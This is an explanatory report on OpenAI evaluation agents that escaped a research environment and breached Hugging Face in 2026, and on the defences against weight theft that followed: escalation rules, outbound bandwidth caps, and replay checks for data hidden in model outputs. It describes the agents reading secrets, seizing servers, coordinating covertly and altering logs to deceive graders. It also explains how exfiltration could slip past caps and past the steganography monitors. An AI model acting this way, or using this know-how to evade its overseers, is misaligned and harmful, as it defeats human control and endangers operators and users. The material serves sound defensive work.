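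OpenAI's models sometimes tried to alter or erase their outputs and message logs to deceive the benchmark's graders, which might have made OpenAI's own evidence less reliable. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs its graders and monitors use.

### Why hosted models refused to read the logs

Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models hosted by outside providers, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests. A forensic log contains the attacker's real commands and malicious code, so a filter can't easily tell whether a request comes from an attacker or a victim. Hugging Face didn't name the providers.

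Hugging Face's team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, which anyone can download and run. The team ran it on Hugging Face's own machines, so the stolen credentials in the logs were not sent to an outside service. Running the model locally would have this advantage even if every provider relaxed its filters, because incident logs can contain whatever secrets the intruder found.

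thezvi argues that the refusals were partly Hugging Face's fault, because it was using standard access and hadn't applied in advance to the programmes through which OpenAI and Anthropic give vetted defenders fewer restrictions. According to ITPro's *An ‘unprecedented cyber incident’*, OpenAI has since brought Hugging Face into its programme. Applying early is sensible, but it leaves the response team dependent on another company's approval and uptime. SANS recommends testing a capable open-weight model beforehand, and the SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* gives the more general advice not to assume that response tools will work on real attack material.

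Operators of AI clusters already own the hardware for this. They still have to choose a model, test it on realistic logs and reserve some machines that an intruder in the main cluster can't reach. The test should include logs with planted errors, because a model that never refuses may still make up a step in the attack.

### The identity alert of 19 July

At 12:03 UTC on Sunday 19 July (5:03 a.m. at OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters), a monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual calls to identity services, which control what each account and program may do. The calls came from roles, or sets of permissions, associated with the package server. Investigators linked them to ExploitGym, as they had the port sweep three weeks earlier.

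This time OpenAI stopped the evaluation, but staff did not begin shutting down the runs until 17:37, more than five and a half hours after the alert. In the meantime, agents read 956 secrets from a store of passwords and keys, including credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool, and gained full control of a server in the cluster. One agent solved its assigned benchmark task at 17:34, three minutes before the shutdown began.

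OpenAI doesn't explain why staff decided differently than they had on 27 June. Since then, the 5 July outage had shown that ExploitGym agents could take over a server. The new alert was also harder to explain as part of a test, because an evaluation agent has no reason to use the package server's permissions.

Agents from a different internal model caused some of the activity that day. They found keys and code that earlier agents had left in a part of the package server that anyone in the environment could read, and used them to regain administrator access. Responders to an incident like this therefore have to search for what the intruder left behind, because a later intruder, or in this case another group of agents, can use it without repeating the original attack.

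### How the two companies matched their evidence

OpenAI was a Hugging Face customer when Hugging Face disclosed its intrusion. On 17 July, OpenAI asked whether the incident had affected its own data. (OpenAI's earlier timeline gave the date as 16 July, according to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026).) OpenAI did not at first connect the disclosure with the alert of 19 July.

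The link between the two incidents emerged on 20 July, when OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials in files that agents had stored in an outside account. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face so that it could replace them, and learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two of them during its own response. Hugging Face's investigators had also found the same outside account and the network name of OpenAI's package server.

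If the companies had exchanged these details on 17 July, they might have made the connection three days sooner and prevented the activity of 19 July. That depends on when Hugging Face found the server's name, which neither company has published. The centres in 2020 also had to compare records to follow an intruder from one site to another.

### Containment and the search for checkpoints

In the first hours of 20 July, OpenAI's responders disabled 311 repositories on the package server that agents had used for messages, removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, and shut down six of their containers. They reinstalled the compromised nodes and started rebuilding the whole cluster, its database and its storage. OpenAI blocked ExploitGym from running anywhere, denied the research sandboxes outbound network access, and later removed the package server from that environment.

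The intruder ran on OpenAI's own model weights, so containment also meant making those weights unavailable. By 23 July OpenAI reported that it had shut down all work with the affected family of research models and locked down their weights. On 25 July it stopped training and running the main research model and the models derived from it. On 29 July it found and shut down another, little-used checkpoint from the same family.

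Finding that last checkpoint took six days, which suggests that OpenAI had no complete inventory of where its models were running. A copy with little traffic produces few records, though storage and scheduler logs could help an operator find it. OpenAI moved the checkpoints to restricted storage, deleted the available copies from their original locations and began replacing their encryption keys.

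OpenAI also hired outside firms, including CrowdStrike, to help check its findings. Two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, assessed the agents' behaviour independently.

### What the agents took, and the question of weights

Neither company reports that the agents stole model weights. The only thing OpenAI says about its own weights is that it locked them down, and it doesn't say whether any of the 956 secrets could have given access to weight storage. Hugging Face initially said that it had found no evidence of tampering with public models, which doesn't address whether anyone had read private ones. According to a later, broader statement quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), the intrusion affected no customer-facing models.

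The agents also ran commands on 41 dataset workers and downloaded four private code repositories and many credentials. According to the statement that Schneier quotes, they accessed five customer datasets that appeared to be related to the benchmark. SANS reports that Hugging Face said no user data was taken. That is hard to reconcile with the access to customer datasets and with OpenAI's account that an agent downloaded a 731 MB private file from a user's account. The disagreement may be about what counts as user data.

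The 731 MB file was less than 0.04% of the size of a 2 TB checkpoint, so limits on outbound volume designed to catch stolen weights would probably have missed it. The agents also split at least one smaller archive into parts before uploading it.

The affected Hugging Face systems were used to process datasets, not to train models. They handled files uploaded by strangers and ran many short jobs instead of one synchronised job. The incident is therefore better evidence about alert handling than about monitoring on GPU nodes. OpenAI's research environment is closer to a training cluster because it supported training as well as evaluation, but the agents there mostly attacked the package server and the machines around it.

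### OpenAI's new escalation rules

OpenAI now monitors the reasoning and actions of agents in training runs and evaluations of its frontier models, and plans to cover every workload in which a model can use tools. It aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes of a monitor flagging a problem. The most severe alerts page staff at any hour, and those staff may end the experiment. OpenAI expects the teams to pause the activity unless they can conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive. It is also building a way to stop evaluations automatically when nobody answers the page.

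The rule moves the burden of proof to those who want to continue a run. On 27 June, staff let the run continue because they saw no sufficient reason to stop it. Under a strict reading of the rule, tracing the sweep to an evaluation would not have been enough to justify continuing, since the sweep had really happened. Applied to the alert of 19 July, the rule would have required a pause by about 12:33 UTC, more than two hours before agents read the 956 secrets.

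It is less clear whether the rule would have applied to either alert, because it covers alerts from the monitors that read a model's reasoning, and both of these came from a cybersecurity tool. OpenAI is still developing broader severity levels, which should cover attempts to get around boundaries and unauthorised coordination between agents. If staff classify an alert as minor, they may still make the same decision as on 27 June.

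The plan also specifies who may pause an activity, isolate a system, notify outsiders and approve a restart. OpenAI could require whoever approves a restart to read the notes from every recent incident involving the same evaluation. Under that rule, someone with authority to delay the 7 July restart would have seen the message exchange.

False alarms will make the rule harder to follow, since most alerts may prove harmless and staff have only half an hour to resolve each one. OpenAI hasn't published the monitor's false-alarm rate, and staff under pressure to keep experiments running might dismiss alerts too readily.

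Other changes should make alerts easier to trust. OpenAI is adding more sensors on its machines, shared monitoring of identity and network activity, and decoys, such as fake credentials, that no legitimate program should touch. SANS strongly recommends decoys because agents can't easily tell a fake credential from a real one. The agents at Hugging Face collected many credentials, so a decoy among them would have had a good chance of triggering a clear alert on 11 July. OpenAI is also restricting outbound connections and building tools to halt every evaluation of a given type at once.

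### The claim of a page one day earlier

OpenAI claims that its current monitoring would have caught the initial activity and paged the security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. The timing is possible, because agents reached the internet more than three days before they obtained any of Hugging Face's internal data. But nobody has tested the claim independently, and OpenAI hasn't published the method behind it.

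The company improved its searches after it knew which behaviour to look for, so good results on this incident are weak evidence that the searches would catch one that unfolds differently. It also tested a separate tool, its automatic reviewer of risky actions, on recorded runs from the same incident, and found that the tool would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it tried. A fairer test would mix intrusion attempts that the monitor's developers hadn't seen with a normal day's harmless activity, and would report how many false pages the monitor produced.

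A page also has to lead to a decision to stop. OpenAI's responders had already received an alert two weeks before the breach and found a compromised server six days before it. More detailed evidence of the agents' intentions might have persuaded them to stop, and the 30-minute rule would have pushed them towards a pause. Both effects are too uncertain to establish what would have happened.

In September 2026 an outside researcher, Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, reported signs that OpenAI's agents had probed Hugging Face as early as 13 May. *OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*, a Reuters article in The Straits Times, reports that the agents took over two user accounts and sent unusually formatted files to Hugging Face's servers. The researchers who reviewed the evidence found no sign of a breach. OpenAI replied that it had already disclosed the 13 May event, but the researchers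 thought the probing went beyond what its report described. If they are right, OpenAI's retrospective search of millions of recorded runs either missed part of the activity or found it and OpenAI left it out of the report. Running the current monitor on the May records, with the responders unaware of the result, would test OpenAI's claim on events two months before the breach.

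## Anthropic's limits on outbound bandwidth

Anthropic caps the rate at which data can leave the environments that hold its model weights, so a thief needs longer and staff have more time to notice. At OpenAI on 19 July, more than five and a half hours passed between the alert and the start of the shutdown. In that time, an intruder could have removed 2.5 TB at 1 Gbit/s, which is more than a whole 2 TB checkpoint, but only 25 GB at 10 Mbit/s.

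### What Anthropic announced in May 2025

Under its own Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic matches safeguards to the dangers of its models. When it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it adopted stricter safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). It couldn't rule out that the model could significantly help people with basic technical training make biological or chemical weapons, though it had not established this. Someone who stole the weights could run the model without the filters that block such help.

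Anthropic described more than 100 security controls, most of them common at other companies, such as letting only approved programs run. It considered its limits on outbound bandwidth more unusual. These restrict the flow of data out of the environments where model weights are stored, and security systems can block the traffic if unusual bandwidth use suggests a theft. Anthropic called the controls preliminary, but expected the limits to become low enough over time that a thief would find it very difficult to finish stealing the weights before being noticed, even after compromising much of the rest of the company's systems.

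Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the accompanying report, adds that introducing the limits forced the company to find out what data was leaving its systems. That knowledge also gives its SOC a baseline for outbound traffic. According to the report, an employee who wants access to the weights has to authenticate with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission is temporary.

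Neither publication gives the permitted rate or the level of traffic that triggers a block. Anthropic didn't specify how many of its environments the limits covered, or whether they applied to each server, each cluster or a whole data center. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a thief who knew the threshold could stay just below it, but it also prevents outsiders from calculating how long the limits would delay a theft. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report lists bandwidth limits among ten controls that protect the weights. According to ai.rud.is, the company redacted its caveats on six of the ten without identifying which six.

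The idea predates Anthropic's announcement. In Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (2024), Ryan Greenblatt proposed capping the total data leaving the servers that run a model. He gave a 25% chance that this could cheaply prevent theft by anyone who didn't also get past the data center's physical security, and a 60% chance that serious work on it would produce a useful line of defence. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026), a paper on compressing model responses, cites RAND, Greenblatt and Anthropic, the only AI developer of the three, for the approach. OpenAI's published changes after the July intrusion restrict outbound connections, which is different from capping the volume of data.

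### How long a theft would take

The shortest possible time to remove the weights is:

time in seconds = 8 × size in bytes ÷ permitted rate in bits per second

The 8 converts bytes to bits. A 1 TB model takes 8,000 seconds (about 2.2 hours) to transfer at 1 Gbit/s and 800,000 seconds (9.3 days) at 10 Mbit/s. The table also includes a 3 TB model because, according to a reader's comment on *text compression can help secure model weights*, an online post about the *Haiku to Opus* research, Anthropic's February 2026 risk report refers to "multi-terabyte" weights.

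| Permitted rate | Data per day | Time for 1 TB | Time for 3 TB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Gbit/s | 10.8 TB | 2.2 hours | 6.7 hours |
| 100 Mbit/s | 1.1 TB | 22 hours | 2.8 days |
| 10 Mbit/s | 108 GB | 9.3 days | 28 days |

*Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera et al., 2026) showed that compression can greatly reduce the amount of data a thief has to move, so a bandwidth limit based on the full size of the model weights gives defenders less time than expected.

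The limit helps only if the SOC can notice the theft and stop it within that time. OpenAI's new rule gives staff 30 minutes to show that an alert is false before they are expected to pause the activity. At 1 Gbit/s, 225 GB of a 1 TB model would leave in those 30 minutes. The SOC could still stop the theft if the alert came within the first hour and a half, but not if it came after two hours. At 10 Mbit/s, a team that overlooked an alert on Friday evening would still have time to act on Monday.

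In a 2026 incident, Anthropic took much longer to notice misuse of its models than to stop it. Contractors at data-labelling vendors used a stolen API key to reach models they weren't supposed to use. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the access path stayed open for several weeks, until an outsider tipped off the company. Anthropic then contained the incident within 90 minutes. Nobody took weights, and a large outbound transfer should raise an alert that the misuse of a key did not. But if Anthropic took as long to notice a theft of weights, even a transfer lasting 9.3 days would finish before anyone responded. With an immediate alert, a 90-minute response would be fast enough to stop the transfer even at 1 Gbit/s.

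Suppose a SOC has an independent 20% chance each day of discovering an intruder. The chance of discovery is then 1 − 0.8^9.3, or about 87%, over 9.3 days, and about 2% over 2.2 hours. An operator can also calculate the cap from the time its staff need. To give them 72 hours, enough to cover a weekend, the cap for a 1 TB model would have to be about 31 Mbit/s.

### Responses that have to leave

The cap can't be lower than the traffic a public model needs to send its answers to users. *text compression can help secure model weights* roughly estimates that OpenAI produces 1 TB of text a day and that a leading model is also about 1 TB. If the cap were just high enough for that text, defenders would have about one day before a thief could copy out the whole model. In a comment, a reader estimates 1–10 TB of text a day for each data center and 1–10 TB for the model, so the theft could take from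 2.4 hours to ten days.

One terabyte of user traffic a day averages 93 Mbit/s, but demand varies. If the busiest minute needs three times the average, the cap has to be about 280 Mbit/s, which reduces the minimum time to steal a terabyte from a day to eight hours. A thief who used the whole cap would cut off every user and be noticed. Using only the spare capacity would take about 12 hours, but the link would run at its limit throughout, which is easy to detect. A patient thief might add 10% to normal traffic and finish in ten days. That increase could be hard to distinguish from a busy week, so a cap works best with a detector that looks for small, lasting increases as well as sudden ones.

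Greenblatt suggested several ways to reduce legitimate outbound traffic. Users' prompts only have to travel into the data center. If a model writes several answers and chooses the best, only that one has to leave. The model's private reasoning can usually stay inside. Researchers who use the model heavily could work on servers next to it, under their own limit.

His main proposal was to compress the responses using a weaker model whose theft the developer could tolerate. One copy of the weaker model is inside the protected data center and another is outside. As the strong model writes, the inner copy estimates how likely each next word is. Very likely words take almost no data to send, and less likely words take more. The outer copy makes the same estimates, so it can reconstruct the exact text and pass it to the user.

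Greenblatt thought a hundredfold reduction was plausible but was very unsure. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* reports compressing responses from real chatbot conversations to 9% of their original size, without losing any text, after adapting the weaker model to each subject. If all 1 TB a day compressed this well, the 280 Mbit/s cap could fall to 25 Mbit/s and the minimum removal time would rise from eight hours to 3.7 days. Asking the model to rewrite its answers as briefly as possible reduced them to about 3% on mathematics and programming tasks, but users would not receive the original wording.

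These methods work on text. A service that generates images or video has much more data to send, so its cap would have to be higher.

### Copies, exemptions and many servers

Developers also have to copy weights between data centers. Anthropic's models run in data centers that belong to Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and each new version has to reach them. At 10 Mbit/s, a 1 TB copy would take 9.3 days for the developer as well as for a thief. The developer therefore has to exempt approved copies from the limit, and that exemption becomes the best route for a thief. A safer exemption would allow one file to go to one destination during a short period, after two people had approved it. Greenblatt suggested physically carrying some copies from the training data center to the one that serves users, which would avoid the network.

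Other exemptions can build up for routine traffic, such as administrators' remote logins, fault reports to software vendors, and security logs that nodes send to a SIEM, which may be outside the cluster. A thief could avoid a 10 Mbit/s cap by using a single exempt connection at 1 Gbit/s. In 2025, Anthropic listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses" among its next steps, but did not specify which controls had them.

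A cap on each server, like a volume alert on each machine, fails if the thief controls many servers. A thousand servers at 10 Mbit/s each can send 10 Gbit/s, enough to remove 1 TB in 13 minutes. The operator has to limit the total at a point that all the traffic passes through. Greenblatt suggested cables that physically can't carry more than the permitted rate, with several independent devices measuring the traffic, so that an intruder who took over the servers could not raise the limit. Each data center that holds a complete copy of the weights needs its own cap, but a thief inside two of them could still take half the weights from each.

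A limit on outbound data also does not stop an intruder from running the model inside the cluster. Greenblatt thought such unmonitored use was probably much less serious than theft of the weights, but warned that it could still cause huge problems.

### The attackers Anthropic left out

The ASL-3 security standard is meant to protect against hacktivists, criminal groups, terrorist organisations, corporate espionage teams and some insiders. It excludes both state programmes that specifically target Anthropic and about ten other groups with comparable resources. Anthropic justified this by saying that its tests should confirm that the model would not meaningfully increase these groups' ability to do harm. This argument concerns weapons, so it is weaker for a government or competitor that wants the weights for their commercial or military value.

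Anthropic's treatment of insiders caused a public dispute. On 14 May 2025, shortly before it activated ASL-3, Anthropic changed its policy to exclude "sophisticated" insiders. It defined them as insiders who have lasting access to the systems that process the weights or can request temporary access.

In November 2025, a critic argued that Anthropic was probably violating its policy, which promised protection against corporate espionage teams. Claude's weights were in the data centers of three companies that could have such teams, and he argued that a team with an executive's support could get to the machines and extract the weights. He estimated only about a 6% chance that any of the three would consider this worth the risk within a year. His main concern was whether the written commitments meant anything.

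Anthropic's deputy security chief replied that the company applied ASL-3 protections in all its cloud environments, with no exceptions for its partners. Another Anthropic employee first said the attack was out of scope because he counted people with access at the cloud companies as insiders. He later explained that he had meant only people with authorised access to the weights. By that reading, a technician who could reach the machines but lacked that authorisation was in scope, and the employee believed Anthropic was well protected against such a person. He added that he didn't know all the details of how Anthropic had checked its partners' security and would push for clearer wording.

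The critic has the better case on the policy's wording. Its list of attackers refers to "internal employees", and it defines a sophisticated insider by access to systems, not by permission to use the weights. Whether a cloud company's staff could extract the weights is harder to judge. Defenders of the cloud companies pointed out that Amazon's servers give its operators no way into customers' data, and that an outside security firm had reviewed this design. The critic replied that attackers with unlimited physical access have often defeated such protections. Neither side had a test of the machines that run Claude. Bandwidth limits would not stop someone from copying the weights onto a drive, because that doesn't use the network.

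Another objection is that attackers often take over an employee's account, as in the NCSA incidents. If many technical employees count as sophisticated insiders, a criminal group using one of their accounts would be in scope while the employee would not. Two-party approval partly answers this, because a thief with one stolen account still needs a second person to approve.

### Detection at Anthropic in 2026

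Anthropic still aims to be highly protected against most attackers. In the Frontier Safety Roadmap it now publishes under its policy, Anthropic promises protections at least as rigorous as the ASL-3 measures, but the company writes that it can't assure a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers. According to a summary by ai.rud.is, its August 2026 risk report still places sophisticated insiders and state attackers with new chains of zero-day flaws out of scope. Anthropic claims there that no leading AI developer can stop such attackers. It also expects the problem to grow, partly because it is adding computing capacity at providers whose security varies.

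At the end of August, Anthropic reported that it had set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default. This should make exemptions easier to review, because every permitted connection now needs an explicit rule. The company had also reduced the number of people and programs with standing access to systems containing model weights, and expanded monitoring on the machines themselves. It gave no bandwidth figures or detection times.

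Anthropic's roadmap, last updated on 19 October 2026, sets a target of 1 January 2027 for keeping central records of all the company's critical AI development work and using AI systems to search them for security threats and for worrying behaviour by employees or AI agents. Anthropic calls this state "eyes on everything". It would address gaps like the one that left the deleted jobs unexplained. A separate goal, due in July 2027, covers a broad list of security improvements. Anthropic has added the physical security of data centers to that list as it builds more of its own.

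In 2025 Anthropic described bandwidth limits as a step towards keeping weights on isolated networks, which have no outside connection. In May 2026 the company doubted that such networks were feasible within one or two years. By October it had built prototypes to measure how much isolation would slow its work, and it planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. It had given less attention to the physical security that isolated networks would need.

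Anthropic has also built a prototype that checks whether responses come from a specific set of weights. Tighter bandwidth limits give a thief more reason to hide stolen data in the responses that are still allowed out.

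## Checking model outputs for hidden weight leakage

An intruder who controls an inference server, a machine that runs a model to answer users, can hide stolen data in the answers, a technique called steganography. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and often several tokens would read equally well. The intruder can use the stolen data to choose which one the server sends, and an accomplice with an ordinary user account can recover the data from the answers. Neither a reader nor a sensor that counts bytes would notice anything unusual.

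The defense that Rinberg and colleagues proposed in November 2025 relies on the operator's ability to work out afterwards which token the server should have sent.

### Replaying a response with the same seed

The model gives every possible next token a score. In the sampling method the researchers tested, the server adds a random offset to each score and sends the token with the highest total. A starting number called the seed determines all the offsets, so anyone with the model, the prompt and the seed can repeat the calculation.

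Suppose a response so far reads "The boat drifted down the", and the model scores "river" 2.0, "stream" 1.9 and "canal" 0.5. If the seed produces offsets of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.3, the totals are 2.1, 2.7 and 0.8, so the prescribed token is "stream". A server that sent "river" would still produce a fluent sentence, but it would not follow the seed.

The machine that passes messages between users and the inference server logs each prompt, response and seed, along with the versions of the model and code. An isolated verification server then replays a random sample of responses on a trusted copy of the model, and the security team reviews any significant discrepancies.

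The verification server reads the prompt and the logged response together and calculates which token sampling with the seed would select at each position, given the preceding text. It doesn't generate its own response, because the two texts would diverge after one different token. Processing all positions in a single pass typically makes verification three to five times as fast as generating the response.

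### Why honest servers also produce mismatches

An honest server does not always reproduce the prescribed token, so a mismatch alone does not prove an intrusion. Computers round their results, and the order of additions affects the rounding. In arithmetic that keeps three digits, for example, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100, while 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101. The order on a GPU depends on its type, the software, and how many requests the server is handling at that moment. In mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their parts, a tiny difference can also change which parts process the token.

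These differences rarely matter when the totals are 2.7 and 2.1, but they can swap the order of two tokens whose totals are almost equal. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) found in *DiFR* that more than 98% of tokens matched across different GPUs and software. Where the tokens differed, there were typically only two or three candidates.

Load and hardware seem to have a large effect on how much a model's output varies when the prompt and seed stay the same. Rinberg and colleagues sent one prompt with a fixed seed to OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini 1,000 times and found that about 5% of the points in the resulting texts had more than one continuation. With Llama 3.1 8B on a system they controlled, the figure was 0.2%.

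Operators have reasons to run this check even if no one tries to steal the weights. Karvonen and colleagues developed it to detect servers that run a model incorrectly, and they cite a bug at Anthropic that kept the most likely tokens from being chosen and went unnoticed for weeks. Within 300 tokens, their check almost perfectly detected a model whose weights had been compressed to 4 bits. It struggled with the smallest deviations on one model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, when the honest baseline mixed two types of GPU. Matching the verifier's hardware to the server's solved this.

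Karvonen and colleagues also tested fingerprints of the model's internal calculations, which need far fewer tokens to detect a compressed model. These fingerprints don't help against hidden data, because an intruder can choose any text and then compute valid fingerprints for it.

### The limit on leakage

Rinberg and colleagues estimate how likely an honest server would be to send each token, given the seed and some rounding noise. They classify tokens above a likelihood threshold as safe. They call a token below it suspicious if the model ranked it near the top before adding the offsets, and dangerous otherwise. The ranking is necessary because in tests on Qwen3-30B-A3B, about 0.1% of correctly chosen tokens received the worst possible likelihood score.

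This limits how much data an intruder can hide in the output, however clever the encoding. If only one token is acceptable at some position, the intruder can't send anything there without risking detection. A choice between two acceptable tokens can carry one bit, and a choice among eight can carry three. An unrestricted choice from the whole vocabulary could carry about 16 bits.

The researchers tested four open models with 3 to 30 billion parameters, using 500 prompts from real chatbot conversations and responses of up to 500 tokens. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the rule limited leakage to less than 0.5% of what the tokens could theoretically carry. By their estimate, this would slow a thief at least 200-fold, so stealing a 1 TB model would take more than 200 days instead of about one. The one-day figure assumes that stolen data fills the entire output, which would make every answer gibberish. The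 improvement would be smaller against a thief who has to keep the answers readable.

The paper gives the traffic in this example as "1000Gb" a day, which normally means gigabits. That would be 125 GB, so stealing the model would take eight days even without the defense. The one-day figure works only with gigabytes, and a chart elsewhere in the paper assumes 1 TB a day.

The false-positive rate is less clear. The abstract gives it as below 10⁻² (1%), and the introduction gives it as 10⁻² percent (0.01%). The lower figure is more likely, because the paper's charts show the rate in percent. The rate applies to each token, so if flags occur independently, a 500-token honest response has about a 5% chance of containing a flagged token at 0.01% and a 99% chance at 1%. Even at 0.01%, an operator who replayed 500 million responses a day, about 1 TB of text, would have roughly 25 million flagged responses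 a day.

Rinberg and colleagues therefore expect operators to combine the flags by user, request or machine before anyone investigates. They don't recommend a particular method, because they don't know how an intruder would spread the leak.

### What the operator has to trust

An intruder who could write to the log would record the prescribed response and send a different one. The log therefore has to record the response actually sent, on a machine the intruder doesn't control and in a form that reveals later changes. This is a realistic concern, because in OpenAI's July incident, OpenAI's models sometimes tried to alter their own message logs.

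The verification server also needs protection, since it holds another copy of the weights. It only has to send out a verdict on each response it checks, so an operator can limit its outbound traffic far more tightly than an inference server's. The intruder must not be able to predict which responses the server will check. The method doesn't cover other channels, such as the timing of replies. It also misses information that a model gives away in normally generated answers, because those answers would match the replay.

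The seed has to come from a trusted source, because an intruder who could try different seeds until the model wrote something useful to them would pass every check. The paper is inconsistent here too, since its main text assumes that outside attackers may set the seeds but an appendix rules this out. Operators should follow the appendix and generate the seeds themselves.

Defenders also gain a lot by keeping the seed from the inference server. Rinberg and colleagues suggest having a trusted machine release the randomness for each token only after the server has committed to the previous one, so that an intruder can't search ahead for positions with more than one acceptable token. If about 2% of positions offer two choices, as their tests suggest, the intruder can leak at most roughly one bit per 50 tokens. They call this a simplified calculation and note that an intruder might find prompts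 with more such positions.

### Accumulating evidence response by response

A patient intruder may leave too little evidence in any single response, so the operator has to combine evidence from many responses without raising false alarms. Repeating an ordinary test on each response doesn't work, because a test with a 1% false-alarm rate per response has a 92% chance of raising at least one false alarm over 250 honest responses.

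*Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026), a workshop paper for the NeurIPS machine-learning conference, offers a way to combine them. Warr, who works at Anthropic, also co-wrote the other two papers.

The test uses the margin, the gap between the two highest totals, which is 0.6 in the boat example. Rounding is a good explanation for a mismatch at a margin of 0.001 but a poor one at 0.6. In the tests, honest servers sent a different token at about 10–40% of the positions with the smallest margins, depending on the model, and at fewer than 0.1% of those with the largest.

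For each response, the monitor records seven yes-or-no events. One is that the response contains any mismatch, which is weak evidence of leakage because 41–87% of honest responses contain one. The other six each require a mismatch at or above a set margin, and these margins range from 0.045 to 2.2 for Qwen3-32B.

The operator first calibrates the monitor on a server known to be clean. The experiments used 125 honest responses to set the margins and another 125 to measure how often each event happens. The monitor uses a cautious upper bound, q, instead of the measured frequency, because a small sample can understate the true frequency by chance. If an event never occurred in 125 responses, q would still be about 5.6%.

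Each event has its own evidence score, which starts at 1. After every response the monitor updates it:

new evidence = old evidence × (1 + λ × (A − q))

A is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The size of the bet, λ, depends only on earlier responses. It is zero unless the event's frequency so far exceeds q, and it can't exceed 0.5 ÷ q. The alarm goes off when the average of the seven scores reaches 200.

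Suppose q = 0.05 and the bet λ is at its cap of 10. An event multiplies the evidence by 1 + 10 × 0.95 = 10.5, and a response without one multiplies it by 1 − 10 × 0.05 = 0.5. If the other six scores stay at 1, three events in a row bring the average to about 166, just below the alarm, and a fourth brings it to about 1,737. If no event occurs in the first nine responses, λ falls to zero and the evidence stops changing until events become more frequent.

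On honest traffic, the score behaves like the money of a gambler who makes only fair or unfavourable bets, so it isn't expected to grow. A gambler who starts with one dollar and bets this way has at most a 1 in 200 chance of ever reaching 200 dollars, which means the threshold limits false alarms to 0.5%. Adding another 0.5% for the chance that calibration set one of the bounds too low brings the limit to 1% for the whole period of monitoring.

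### Results with and without the seed

Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues tested the monitor on four open models against two simulated intruders. One could see the model's scores but not the seed, so it often deviated at wide margins. The other knew the seed and deviated only where two tokens were nearly tied, which carries less data but looks more like rounding error. For each setting, the researchers drew 1,000 streams of 250 responses from a pool of 250.

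| Model | Without the seed: median responses to alarm | With the seed, slowest leak: streams caught (bits per token) | With the seed, middle rate | With the seed, fastest leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 6 | 0% (0.007) | 46% (0.018) | 100% (0.036) |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 10 | 0% (0.010) | 0% (0.024) | 2% (0.046) |
| Qwen3-32B | 9 | 6% (0.010) | 100% (0.026) | 100% (0.047) |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 14 | 0% (0.007) | 0% (0.017) | 0% (0.030) |

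The monitor detected every stream from the intruder without the seed. In six of the twelve settings it detected no streams from the intruder with the seed, and in three more it missed most of them. It did worst on OLMoE-1B-7B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, mixture-of-experts models whose honest servers produce more mismatches at wide margins, which makes the intruder harder to detect. Four models are too few to establish that the architecture is the cause.

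None of the 1,000 honest streams raised an alarm, but they all reuse the same 250 honest responses, so this is weaker evidence than 1,000 independent streams would give. The 1% limit depends on the mathematics and on the assumption that future traffic resembles the calibration traffic.

The researchers also ran the earlier rule of Rinberg and colleagues as an alarm that goes off at the first dangerous token. It fired on 98–100% of honest streams, because honest servers occasionally had a mismatch on a low-ranked token, which counts as dangerous. It fired on none of the streams from the intruder without the seed, because that intruder chose only high-ranked tokens, which count as suspicious at worst.

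This comparison is harsh on the rule, because its designers left operators to decide how to combine flags. A stream of 250 responses from Qwen3-30B-A3B contains about 70,000 tokens, so a false-positive rate of 0.01% would produce about seven flags. If a single flag raised a hard alarm, nearly every honest stream would trigger one. That is a good reason not to page staff over single tokens, but it doesn't affect the limit on how much data can leak.

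Both simulated intruders relied on an accomplice who received the model's probabilities for the most likely tokens along with the text. Anthropic's API does not return these probabilities, and Google is phasing them out for its latest models. Withholding them blocks the method used in the experiments, but a slower method could work from the text alone.

### From four small models to a public service

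The experiments sent each model one request at a time and used the same software for generation and replay. They therefore did not test changes in the number of simultaneous requests, which Rinberg and colleagues call the most common source of numerical noise. A busy service would probably produce more mismatches even without a leak, so the monitor might miss leaks there that it caught in the experiments. Neither group tested speculative decoding, a common way to speed up a model by having a smaller one draft its text. Some versions accept any draft token that is likely enough, which would give an intruder more tokens to choose from.

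The 1% limit holds only while the prompts, model, hardware and software match those used in calibration. A new customer who sends mostly code could change the frequency of mismatches, and an accomplice can choose prompts to do the same. An operator could calibrate separately for different kinds of prompt, and would have to recalibrate after every software change. Each recalibration starts a new test with its own 1% risk, so weekly updates would repeat that risk 52 times a year. If the intruder were already on the server during calibration, the leak would become part of the baseline.

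Replay seems to need a manageable amount of compute, but how much depends on what the operator wants to find. If 1% of all responses carry hidden data, Rinberg and colleagues calculate that checking 12,460 random responses gives a 99% chance of including at least 100 of them. That is one in 40,000 of a day's 500 million responses. But an intruder may control only one server out of, say, 10,000, and pooling its responses with those from the other servers would hide the excess of mismatches, so the operator would need a separate monitor for each server. At one check in 40,000, each monitor would receive about 1.2 responses a day, and the slowest median in the table, 14 responses, would take 11 days. Checking 14 responses per server every hour would mean replaying about 0.7% of all traffic, which still seems reasonable. For a very large model, the verification server would also need several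 GPU nodes just to hold the weights.

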